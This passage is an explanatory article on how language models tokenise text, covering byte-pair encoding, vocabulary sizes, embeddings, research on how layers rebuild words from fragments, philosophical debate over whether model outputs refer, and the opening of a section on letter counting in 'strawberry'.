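# Tokenisation in language models: words, numbers, letter counting, arithmetic and tools

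## How is text turned into numbers before a language model reads it?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks made of long chains of matrix multiplications with a few simple non-linear steps in between. The matrices contain billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over enormous quantities of text until the model predicts well. Matrix multiplication works only on numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers before the model can process it, and the model's output has to be converted back into text.

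In tokenisation, the first step, an ordinary program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. Each token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the tokeniser passes the token's number in that list, its token ID, to the neural network. The network uses each ID to look up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does its computation on these embeddings. The tokeniser is not part of the network. As Raschka writes, it "sits outside the transformer", the network design that nearly all current language models share.

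People often blame tokenisation when language models miscount letters or get sums wrong. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the details of how text is converted into numbers.

### From characters to tokens

Jiang (2026), in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, follows the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." through a model. The sentence is already stored on disk as numbers. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes, and each byte is a number from 0 to 255. Capital T is 84, h is 104, and a space is 32. English letters, spaces and full stops take one byte each, so the sentence's 23 characters take 23 bytes. The seven letters of "München" take eight bytes, because ü needs two.

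Byte-level models read the bytes directly, but most models read larger units called tokens. A tokeniser splits the 23 bytes of "The cat sat on the mat." into seven tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on", " the", " mat" and ".". Each space is included in the token for the word after it.

Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, lists the stages of tokenisation in its guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). A normaliser may standardise the text, for instance by putting everything in lower case. A pre-tokeniser then makes a rough first cut, typically into words. The main algorithm divides each chunk into vocabulary entries, a post-processor adds special tokens such as a marker for the start of the text, and a decoder converts IDs back into text. The tokeniser of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, splits "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world", with the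 IDs 9906 and 1917. In a chat, the software also puts special tokens around each message to mark whose turn it is.

Tokenisers differ in how they first split text. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-3.2, Qwen-3, Llama 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss all use pattern-matching rules, Gemma 3 uses a simpler rule based on spaces, and the older CodeLlama skips this step. Such rules can also determine how a long number splits into groups of digits, which matters for arithmetic.

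### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

The vocabulary nearly always comes from byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words into smaller units for translation systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the method used by GPT, Llama and Mistral, and Jiang and Gong add GPT-5 and Qwen-3.

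The procedure starts with single characters as the only tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text (the corpus) and merges the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it occurs. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Together these have 79 letters, of ten different kinds. The pairs e+s and s+t each occur 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". Next come w+e with 8, then l+o and o+w with 7 each. The program breaks ties by taking the pair it met first, so it merges e+s before s+t.

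| Merge | Count | The four words afterwards | Tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·e·s·t, w·i·d·e·s·t | 79 |
| e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t | 70 |
| es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est | 61 |
| l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est | 54 |
| lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est | 47 |

Pairs must be recounted after each merge. The pair w+e began with 8 occurrences, but 6 of those were in "newest", where the e now belongs to "es". The count for w+e therefore drops to 2, below that of l+o.

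The four merges add four tokens to the ten letters, for a vocabulary of 14. To tokenise "lowest", which is not in the corpus, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order they were learned: l·o·w·es·t, then l·o·w·est, then lo·w·est, then low·est. The two resulting tokens happen to be the meaningful parts of the word, but the tokeniser uses no grammar rules. It has "est" in its vocabulary because that sequence was frequent in the corpus.

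Sennrich and colleagues add a special mark to the end of each word so that the original spacing can be restored. In their version, the third merge joins "est" to that mark (9 occurrences again), so "lowest" ends in a token that represents "est" at the end of a word. Current tokenisers mostly attach the space to the front of the next word instead.

The designer has to choose only the number of merges. Three more merges on the toy corpus, each with a count of 6, would fuse "newest" into a single token, and with enough merges every common word gets its own entry. Most tokenisers since GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so they can encode any input. GPT-2's tokeniser then makes 50,000 merges, for 50,256 ordinary tokens. Jiang and Gong give 100,256 and 199,998 for OpenAI's later tokenisers, 128,000 for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen-3, 200,000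 for Llama 4 and 262,144 for Gemma 3.

### Why pieces of words

Many systems before 2015 used whole words as their units, but no fixed list can include every word. Sennrich and colleagues report that translation models of the time were usually limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, while German can form new compounds indefinitely (their example is a word for a sewage treatment plant). Models replaced any word not on their list with a single "unknown" symbol. In Jiang's comparison, a word-level tokeniser loses "unbelievable", while a subword tokeniser splits it into "un", "believ" and "able".

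Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from their German training data and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names, which a system can often translate or copy piece by piece. They then tested subword models, which split words into pieces, on translation from English to German. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well the individual words of its output matched a reference translation. For rare words, a word-level model with an "unknown" symbol scored 20.4, one that looked unknown words up in a dictionary scored 36.8, and the best subword model scored 41.8. On words absent from the training data, the dictionary system scored higher than the subword model, 36.8 to 33.6. But the subword model needed no dictionary and could produce words that were not in its training data.

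Splitting text into single characters would solve the problem of unknown words even more simply, but it makes the input long. Longer inputs take more computation in a transformer, because each position combines information from itself and every position before it. The cat sentence has 28 such pairs of positions when split into seven tokens and 276 when split into 23 characters. Sennrich and colleagues also found in early trials that translation with single characters worked poorly.

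So subwords are a compromise between two drawbacks, and they have remained standard for a decade. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that leading models use subwords almost exclusively, but that researchers do not agree on which property of subwords helps models learn so well.

There is also no agreed best size for the vocabulary. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how Arcee compared sizes by training a 200,000-token vocabulary and cutting it down to make smaller ones. This works because BPE always makes its merges in the same order, so the first 131,000 entries are exactly what a shorter run would have produced. The large vocabulary did consistently better in small trials, especially for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and French. Arcee also tried tokens that span several words. These reduced the number of tokens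 in English text by about 29 per cent but did not improve the resulting models, so the lab dropped them.

Results like these are hard to compare across labs, because the usual measure, bits per byte, is itself sensitive to the tokeniser. It is roughly how much information the model still needs, per byte of text, to identify what comes next, so lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, applied it to models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models should all score the same, but their scores varied with the vocabulary. In the cat sentence, for example, a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens takes about 15 bits per token, so seven tokens spread over 23 bytes come to about 4.6 bits per byte. With only the 256 byte values as the vocabulary, the figure is 8 bits per byte. On English web text the untrained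 models scored best at a vocabulary of about 24,000, on Hindi at 504 and on Russian at 117,000. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models, one network paired with 85 different tokenisers, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four standard tests (the strongest, on school mathematics problems, was −0.30), so a vocabulary that scores better on this measure may not make a better model.

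### One word, several splits

A BPE tokeniser treats "lowest", "Lowest" and " lowest" as different strings, although a reader sees the same word. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains a capital L and a space. Then "lowest" is two tokens, "low" and "est", but "Lowest" is four, L·o·w·est, because the merge l+o applies only to a lowercase l. With a space in front, the word is three tokens: the space, "low" and "est". Real vocabularies reduce this effect, since common words are frequent enough to have separate entries with and without a capital or a space. In Jiang's slides, "The" and "the" share the ID 20, which is a mistake, because a tokeniser that preserves capitals has a separate entry for each.

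The training text matters as much. Sennrich and colleagues give a second toy vocabulary, also with four merges, built from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". It splits "lower" into "low" and "er", and "lowest" into "low", "e", "s" and "t". The vocabulary in the table above instead splits "lowest" into two pieces and "lower" into three.

Tokenisers tend to split names in odd places. *Tokenization*, a set of course notes, shows "Binghamton University" as "B", "ingham", "ton" and " University". LMU Munich's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". Neither "ingham" nor "LM" is a unit of meaning in these names, and a tokeniser has no way to choose pieces by meaning.

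Different models can therefore receive different token sequences for the same text, even within one product line. Anthropic changed the tokeniser between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and warned users that the same input could take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens. This was the first such change in a Claude model, as far as Willison (2026) could tell in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. Other models have similar tokenisers despite coming from separate organisations. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenisers and notes that two such open models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, both built their vocabularies on the one from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

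### From token IDs to embeddings

A token ID is a label, like the number on a football shirt. In SmolLM3's vocabulary "Hello" is 9906 and " world" is 1917, and it doesn't matter that the first number is about five times the second. Low IDs often go to common strings, because many tokenisers number their tokens in the order of the merges, but the network never does arithmetic on the ID. If the IDs of any two tokens were swapped, along with the matching rows in the model's tables, the output would be exactly the same.

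The network needs numbers it can multiply, and the textbook way to represent a token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, shows "motel" and "hotel" as two rows of fifteen digits, with the 1 in a different position in each. These vectors don't show that the two words have similar meanings.

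Multiplying the one-hot vector by a matrix fixes that. The embedding matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary. Take four tokens and rows of three made-up numbers:

```
low   [  0.5  -1.0   0.2 ]
est   [ -0.3   0.8   0.1 ]
e     [  0.0   0.4  -0.6 ]
r     [  0.7   0.1   0.3 ]
```

The one-hot vector for "est" is [0 1 0 0]. Multiplying it by the matrix adds 0 times the first row, 1 times the second, 0 times the third and 0 times the fourth, which gives the second row, [−0.3 0.8 0.1]. Because the result is always a copy of one row, software skips the multiplication and looks the row up, as Educative explains in its course on the subject. *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*, a teaching page about Alibaba's Qwen3.5, gives the real example of the token " cat", which is number 9059 and picks out one of 248,320 rows.

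Llama 2 7B, an older open model that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Llama 2*, shows how large the embedding matrix is at full scale. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131,072,000 entries, or roughly 2 per cent of the model's approximately 7 billion parameters. Krishna mentions word lists of 500,000 entries and more, and at the same width a list that long would need over 2 billion parameters for the matrix alone. The extra parameters from a large vocabulary matter less as models grow, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, call them negligible above 100 billion parameters.

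A text of n tokens becomes n one-hot vectors, which form a matrix with n rows and 32,000 columns. Multiplying this by the embedding matrix gives a matrix with n rows and 4,096 columns. For the cat sentence, the input to Llama 2 7B's layers is a 7 by 4,096 table of 28,672 numbers, plus one more row if the tokeniser adds a start marker. The layers receive no other information about the text. The table doesn't contain the letters c, a and t, except for any trace of the spelling that training has encoded in the row for " cat".

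Embeddings start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them along with the model's other parameters. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "motel" and "hotel" have similar embeddings even though their one-hot vectors have no such similarity.

Tokens that hardly occur in training are learned poorly. In a model with separate tables for input and output, a token's input row gets no useful adjustment from any training step in which the token is absent, so it stays near its random starting value or decays towards zero. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in about two dozen open models. They ranked each vocabulary by signs of under-training in the embeddings, then prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2 per cent. They counted a token as confirmed if the model still gave it a probability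 below 1 per cent. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary, and Llama 2 7B had 20.

The cause is usually a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model, since developers build the tokeniser first and often from other data. Land and Bartolo's results include something close to a controlled experiment. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokeniser from the same text they trained the model on, and only 10 of its tokens failed the test. OLMo v1.7 reused that tokeniser with different training data, and 178 failed. The paper's title comes from " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which other developers later reused. When asked about "TheNitrome", an older OpenAI model described curry, but it gave a sensible answer about a games company when a space separated "The" from "Nitrome".

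BPE itself also produces unused tokens, because it keeps the parts of every merge. In the toy corpus, "es" now occurs only inside "est", and "lo" only inside "low". The letters l, o, s and t also occur only inside longer tokens, so six of the 14 tokens never appear on their own. A model trained on that corpus would learn nothing about them. Land and Bartolo found unused tokens of this kind in real vocabularies too. Their counts cover models from 2024 and earlier, and developers can now check for the problem before release.

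### Through the layers and back to text

The 7 by 4,096 table, which has one row per token, now passes through a stack of layers without changing shape. After each layer, a token's row is called its hidden state. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block.

Attention moves information between rows. It multiplies each row with three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the row for "sat", it compares the query of "sat" with the keys of "the", "cat" and "sat". In Jiang's example with toy numbers, the comparisons give scores of 1, 0 and 1, and a function called softmax turns these into weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, which add up to one. The values of the three tokens are [2, 0], [0, 2] and [1, 1], so their weighted sum is [1.26, 0.74], which becomes the new contribution to the row for "sat". (A real model first divides the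 scores by the square root of the key's length, to keep them from growing too large.) In a sentence such as "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the same mechanism can carry information from "animal" into the row for "it". In these models, a row can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

That calculation doesn't depend on word order, so the model has to supply positions separately. In Jiang's account, which follows the original 2017 transformer, a position vector is part of the sum that forms each input row. Llama models encode position in the queries and keys instead.

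The feed-forward block then processes each row separately, so no information passes between rows. It multiplies the row by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the original row. It uses the same matrices for every row. The next layer repeats both parts with its own parameters.

After its last layer, the model turns rows back into tokens by multiplying each row by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. In Llama 2 7B this gives 32,000 scores per row, which softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. Training uses the predictions from every row, but when the model is writing, it uses only the last row's prediction. For the input "The cat sat on the", Jiang gives illustrative probabilities of 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor" and 0.11 for "sofa", with the remainder spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

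One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one such set of probabilities. The software around the model picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, appends its ID to the input, and starts the next pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Meanwhile, the tokeniser's decoder looks up the string for each new ID and joins the strings together, spaces included. It sometimes has to wait, because a rare character can be split across several tokens and can't be displayed until its last byte arrives.

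## Does a language model process words or matrices of numbers?

A language model takes in tokens, many of which are fragments of words, such as "ingham", and processes them mostly by matrix multiplication. Whether these operations build anything that acts as a word is a separate question.

Neither answer settles whether a model handles "Binghamton" as three separate fragments all the way through or forms a single internal representation of the whole name. Researchers have run many experiments on this since 2024, mostly on small open models whose hidden states they can read and change.

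### Putting the fragments back together

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and point out that none of the four pieces means anything like north or east. Models cope with such splits surprisingly well, so something in the layers must combine the pieces, a process researchers call detokenisation. It happens inside the network and is separate from the tokeniser's job of joining output tokens into text.

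The obvious place to look for information about a whole word is the row for its last token. Since no row can draw on later tokens, the row for "astern" is the first that can contain information about all of "northeastern".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokeniser splits into two, three or four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words while keeping each in its usual position, so "ing" still came last. They ran the words and nonwords through Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and used a probe to try to tell them apart from the last token's hidden state alone. A probe is a small separate classifier that shows what information a hidden state contains. This one classified each hidden state using the labels of the four most similar hidden states in a set of labelled examples.

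The probe did little better than chance (50 per cent) in the first layers, improved quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13. It might only have been detecting that certain fragments often occur together, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, where the fragments are just as familiar but the word is unfinished. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent, so most of the signal depends on the word being complete.

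Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model can identify a particular word, not just tell words from nonwords. They took words that have a token of their own, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces ("ca" and "ts"). At each layer they compared the last piece's hidden state with every row of the embedding matrix. By layer 15 the closest row was the original word's in more than 80 per cent of cases, and for 93.2 per cent of the words this happened in at least one layer. For misspelt words, which also break into unusual pieces, the closest row was the correctly spelt word's about 40 per cent of the time at the best layer.

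A word like "northeastern" has no row of its own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model itself could recover the word from a hidden state. They copied the last token's hidden state into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model was asked to repeat twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 per cent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6 per cent of these words, no layer gave a vector that worked. Kaplan and colleagues take these failures as a hint that the model's "inner lexicon", the stock of words it can recognise beyond the tokeniser's list, has gaps. But the information might be there in a form that this prompt can't bring out, or might be spread over several tokens.

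Feucht and colleagues found different evidence of the same process. They trained probes to predict the token at a given position, and the tokens just before it, from that position's hidden state. The probes work well in the early layers for most positions, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name they stop working after a few layers. In "Star Wars", for example, they can no longer recover "Star", or even "Wars", from the hidden state at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites the identities of its tokens.

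They also tried, with less success, to use this "erasure" to list a model's inner vocabulary by cutting documents into the segments with the strongest effect. From 500 Wikipedia articles they recovered about 1,800 segments for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but these covered under 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only about 5 per cent of the segments were words or names. Others were longer phrases, such as "thank you for your understanding". There is no correct list to check these results against, so it is hard to say whether the odd segments are errors or things the model treats as units.

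### Whether the model uses the rebuilt words

Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a probe can find information the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see what the model can no longer do.

Kaplan and colleagues did this with capital cities. Llama 2 7B completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly for 95 per cent of countries when the name was a single token, and for 88 per cent when they split the name in two. Accuracy then fell to 41 per cent when they deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole country name, which occurred in only about 5 per cent of layers. Deleting the same number of feed-forward outputs at random lowered accuracy to 74 per cent, so some of the drop comes from deleting any outputs, but most of it comes from deleting those that matched the name.

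An even harsher test is to give the model only single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained on ordinary tokens this way. They measured how many of the original tokens appeared among the five best matches for the hidden states in at least one position. The table gives their results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

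| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Original tokens recovered, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Accuracy dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues subtracted the recovered word's direction from the hidden states from an early layer onward. Subtracting it from a late layer onward made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the information. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the early layers also reduced both word recovery and accuracy.

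Yang and colleagues conclude that models handle spelt-out text by rebuilding words rather than by reasoning over characters. The evidence for this is good within each model but less consistent across models. Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses about 36 points, while Qwen loses 2. Part of the reason may be that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and the rest too late to be of much use. Yang and colleagues say they cannot trace the differences between model families to any one design feature.

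The most practical evidence is that a model can use the rebuilt words as vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues added the fused vectors to a model's vocabulary, so that a word which used to take several tokens took one. They trained only a small adjustment for the new entries, without changing the model's existing parameters. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent before the change. Across three collections of text, the number of input tokens fell by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

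### How one layer assembles a word

These experiments place detokenisation in the early and middle layers but don't show which part does what. Busigin and Pinter (2026) broke the process down in more detail in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, again mainly in Llama 2 7B.

In one experiment, researchers artificially split words that have a single token, and the model's predictions depended heavily on where the split fell. "Advanced" is one token in Llama 2's vocabulary. If the model receives ad·vanced instead, it predicts almost the same next tokens as for the intact word, such as "technology". If it receives advance·d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", because it has treated the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

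Busigin and Pinter define a measure called canonicity. They run the split word and the intact word through the model separately, then take the cosine similarity between the hidden states of their last tokens at layer 30, near the end of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a high value means that the model has rebuilt the word. The model's most likely next token also matched that of the intact word more often when canonicity was high, in 78 per cent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24 per cent among the lowest fifth.

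They then built thousands of pairs, each with one split that works and one that fails. In some pairs the second token is the same, as in po·or (0.91) and err·or (0.48). The difference must then come from the first token, and only attention can carry it from there to the second. In other pairs the first token is the same, as in fo·lder (0.94) and fo·od (0.51). Attention then has nearly the same information to carry, so the difference must arise at the second token itself.

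The tool for tracing the difference is activation patching, which copies a piece of one run into another. For the pair po·or and err·or it goes like this:

1. Run the model on po·or and record what each component produces.
2. Run it on err·or, but at one chosen component replace the output at the second token with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual.
4. Measure how similar the hidden state at layer 30 is to the one for the intact word "poor".

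Without the patch, the result looks less like "poor" than po·or does. The score is the share of that difference that the patch removes, so it is 0 if the chosen component contributes nothing and 1 if it contributes everything.

Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than patching any other single component. On average it raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for successful splits. An attention output copied from an unrelated word closed only 8 per cent. Attention in layer 1 also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter ran the same test on pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words.

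For the pairs with a shared first token, such as fo·lder and fo·od, the result reversed. Patching the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53 per cent. So attention brings over information from the first token, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second. The three attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that contribute most write vectors only slightly similar to the embedding of the whole word, with a similarity of about 0.05.

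Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion. About 80 per cent of the gap closes by layer 2 for words of two tokens, and by layer 6 for words of six. The middle tokens pass information towards the last one, each about a layer later than the one before.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, but at different depths. Models that encode the relative position of tokens inside the attention step, as Llama does, closed 80 per cent of the gap within one to five layers, while models that add a learned position vector to each input row needed five to ten. They suspect that relative positions help attention pick out the token immediately before, but they have not tested this.

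All of these results concern English words that have their own token, because measuring canonicity requires a single-token version to compare with. They leave out rare words, technical terms and most names, which are the words that tokenisers split in practice.

### Looked up or put together?

The two groups agree that attention gathers the pieces and that the feed-forward block then produces the word, but they disagree about how the block does this. Kaplan and colleagues think it looks the word up. They propose that the inner lexicon is stored in the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had described as a kind of memory where certain input patterns trigger stored outputs. In their experiment with misspelt words, feed-forward outputs matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70 per cent of words, and did so a few layers before the hidden state did. In another test, they split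 words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the matching outputs. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while random deletions had almost no effect.

Busigin and Pinter think that the block computes the word by a continuous transformation of its input. They multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. Average canonicity was 0.78 at a factor of 0, rose to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, and declined beyond that. They found no threshold or step, which they argue rules out a lookup, in which an entry either matches or doesn't.

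That argument seems hasty, because their factor scales the block's output after the block has produced it. If the block had fetched a stored vector, adding half of that vector would probably also move the hidden state part of the way and give a smooth curve. Varying the input gradually would be a better test of whether something inside the block switches on. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim a strict dictionary either. They call the lexicon "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors for one word and may store the same word in more than one layer.

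The two accounts differ more clearly in what they predict for words without a token of their own. If the model looks words up, some should simply be missing, which would fit the 22.6 per cent that Kaplan and colleagues never recovered. If it applies a continuous transformation, results should get gradually worse for unfamiliar combinations, and a test that counts only exact repetitions would report many of those as missing too. Neither group has yet run an experiment that distinguishes the two accounts on such words.

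### Why "only matrices" does not rule out words

A language model only multiplies matrices, but so does every neural network. A network that labels photographs starts from numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and one that transcribes speech starts from numbers that describe the sound. Both then do much the same arithmetic as a language model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes models that turn images and text into vectors in one shared space, where a picture lies close to a fitting caption. "Matrices" describes all of these models equally well, so we can't learn from that word what information any of them has extracted from its input.

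*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have some capacity because a simpler description of it, such as "linear algebra operations", is also true. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. The capacity depends on whether the simple operations, organised in the right way, carry out the more complex process.

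Descriptions of a model in terms of words and in terms of numbers can both be correct and useful for different things. Someone who did all the multiplications for advance·d by hand would predict "raft" exactly, but the arithmetic alone would not show what had gone wrong. The explanation that the model took "d" for the start of a new word is short and also covers other cases. For example, Busigin and Pinter report that show·n leads to "ights", as in "nights". But the word-level description doesn't explain why one split works and another fails. Explaining that requires examining the tokens and the layers.

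The "it's just matrices" argument fails to show that a model lacks words, but its failure doesn't show that the model has them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) attack the same style of reasoning as the "Just an X" fallacy, and they also defend the view that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs and intentions. The experiments on detokenisation support only the much smaller claim that models build whole-word states from fragments and depend on them, at least for common English words in fairly small models.

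### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, distinguish words as strings of symbols, which may or may not mean anything, from words as meaningful units of a language. Sceptics accept that models produce words in the first sense but doubt that they do in the second, usually because the models have only encountered text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown signs, and nothing connects a sign to a thing in the world. Harnad was thinking of older AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, but the worry also applies to vectors. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in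 2020. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they treat meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate, and hold that a model trained only on form has no access to that.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people don't need such access either. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke may know nothing else about Peano, and his one belief fits Gödel better. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that something outside the speaker's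 head fixes what a word refers to. A model learns from text whose words have the same kind of history, so the model's isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring.

The externalist reply leaves open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers or is more like the ants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it lacks the intentions a speaker needs. The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If Sita says it believing she is looking at the animal, and it is really a cricket bat, most people would say that her sentence is false, even if everyone around her takes her to mean the cricket bat. What she said depends on what she intended. The history of the word "bat" doesn't determine which she meant, because it leads back to both things. Since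 models have no such intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, nothing settles what their sentences say.

The example shows that a word's history is not always enough. The claim that nothing in a model could do the job of the intention is weaker. Models use context to separate the senses of ambiguous expressions, such as Rhee's example of Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Whether an internal state that does this could count as an intention depends on what an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen think that referring takes, at most, an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. They warn against setting a higher standard for models than for small children, who refer to things without any theory of reference, and they leave open whether models meet even this standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things from a model's output, and deny only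 that the output has a literal meaning of its own.

Other replies depend less on the speaker. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their point is that "prime number" and "quark" have no direct link to perception in humans either, and that a learner can pick up relations between concepts from text. This argument works better for "prime number" than for "dog", where a link to actual dogs seems to be a large part of the meaning.

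Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the model's internal states instead of its place in a community. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of human writers, and if training kept the state because it carried that information. They think that training a chatbot to give accurate answers can meet the second condition, since accuracy depends on how the world is. A commenter on their blog post about the paper correctly points out, as an objection, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states refer, and say explicitly that this does not amount to understanding.

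If reference comes from a word's history, the detokenisation experiments don't affect whether a model's words refer, because "northeastern" has the same history whether or not the model ever represents it as a single state. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, internal states do matter, and the state for a rebuilt word is a natural candidate for one that refers. That state need not correspond to a human concept, though. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what models represent may be partly "alien", because training rewards whatever helps prediction, and the categories that help may not be the ones people use.

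## Does a model know which letters are inside a token?

A language model never receives the letters of its tokens. Yet current models can usually spell the words they use, so they must learn spelling during training.

Experiments separately test whether a model knows which letters a token contains, where each letter stands, and how long the token is. A model might know only some of this. Finding the third letter of a word requires the order of its letters, counting r's requires knowing how many each token contains, such as two in "berry", and deciding whether a word still fits on a line requires only its length.

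### What tokenisation preserves

A tokeniser's decoder can rebuild the text from the tokens, so the letters are recoverable. The best-known test word is "strawberry", which models often said had two r's. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the word's typical split as st·raw·berry. The split also appears in print as str·raw·berry, which must be a mistake, because those pieces spell "strrawberry". The tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, for a total of 3. Any other valid split, such as str·aw·berry, gives the same total.

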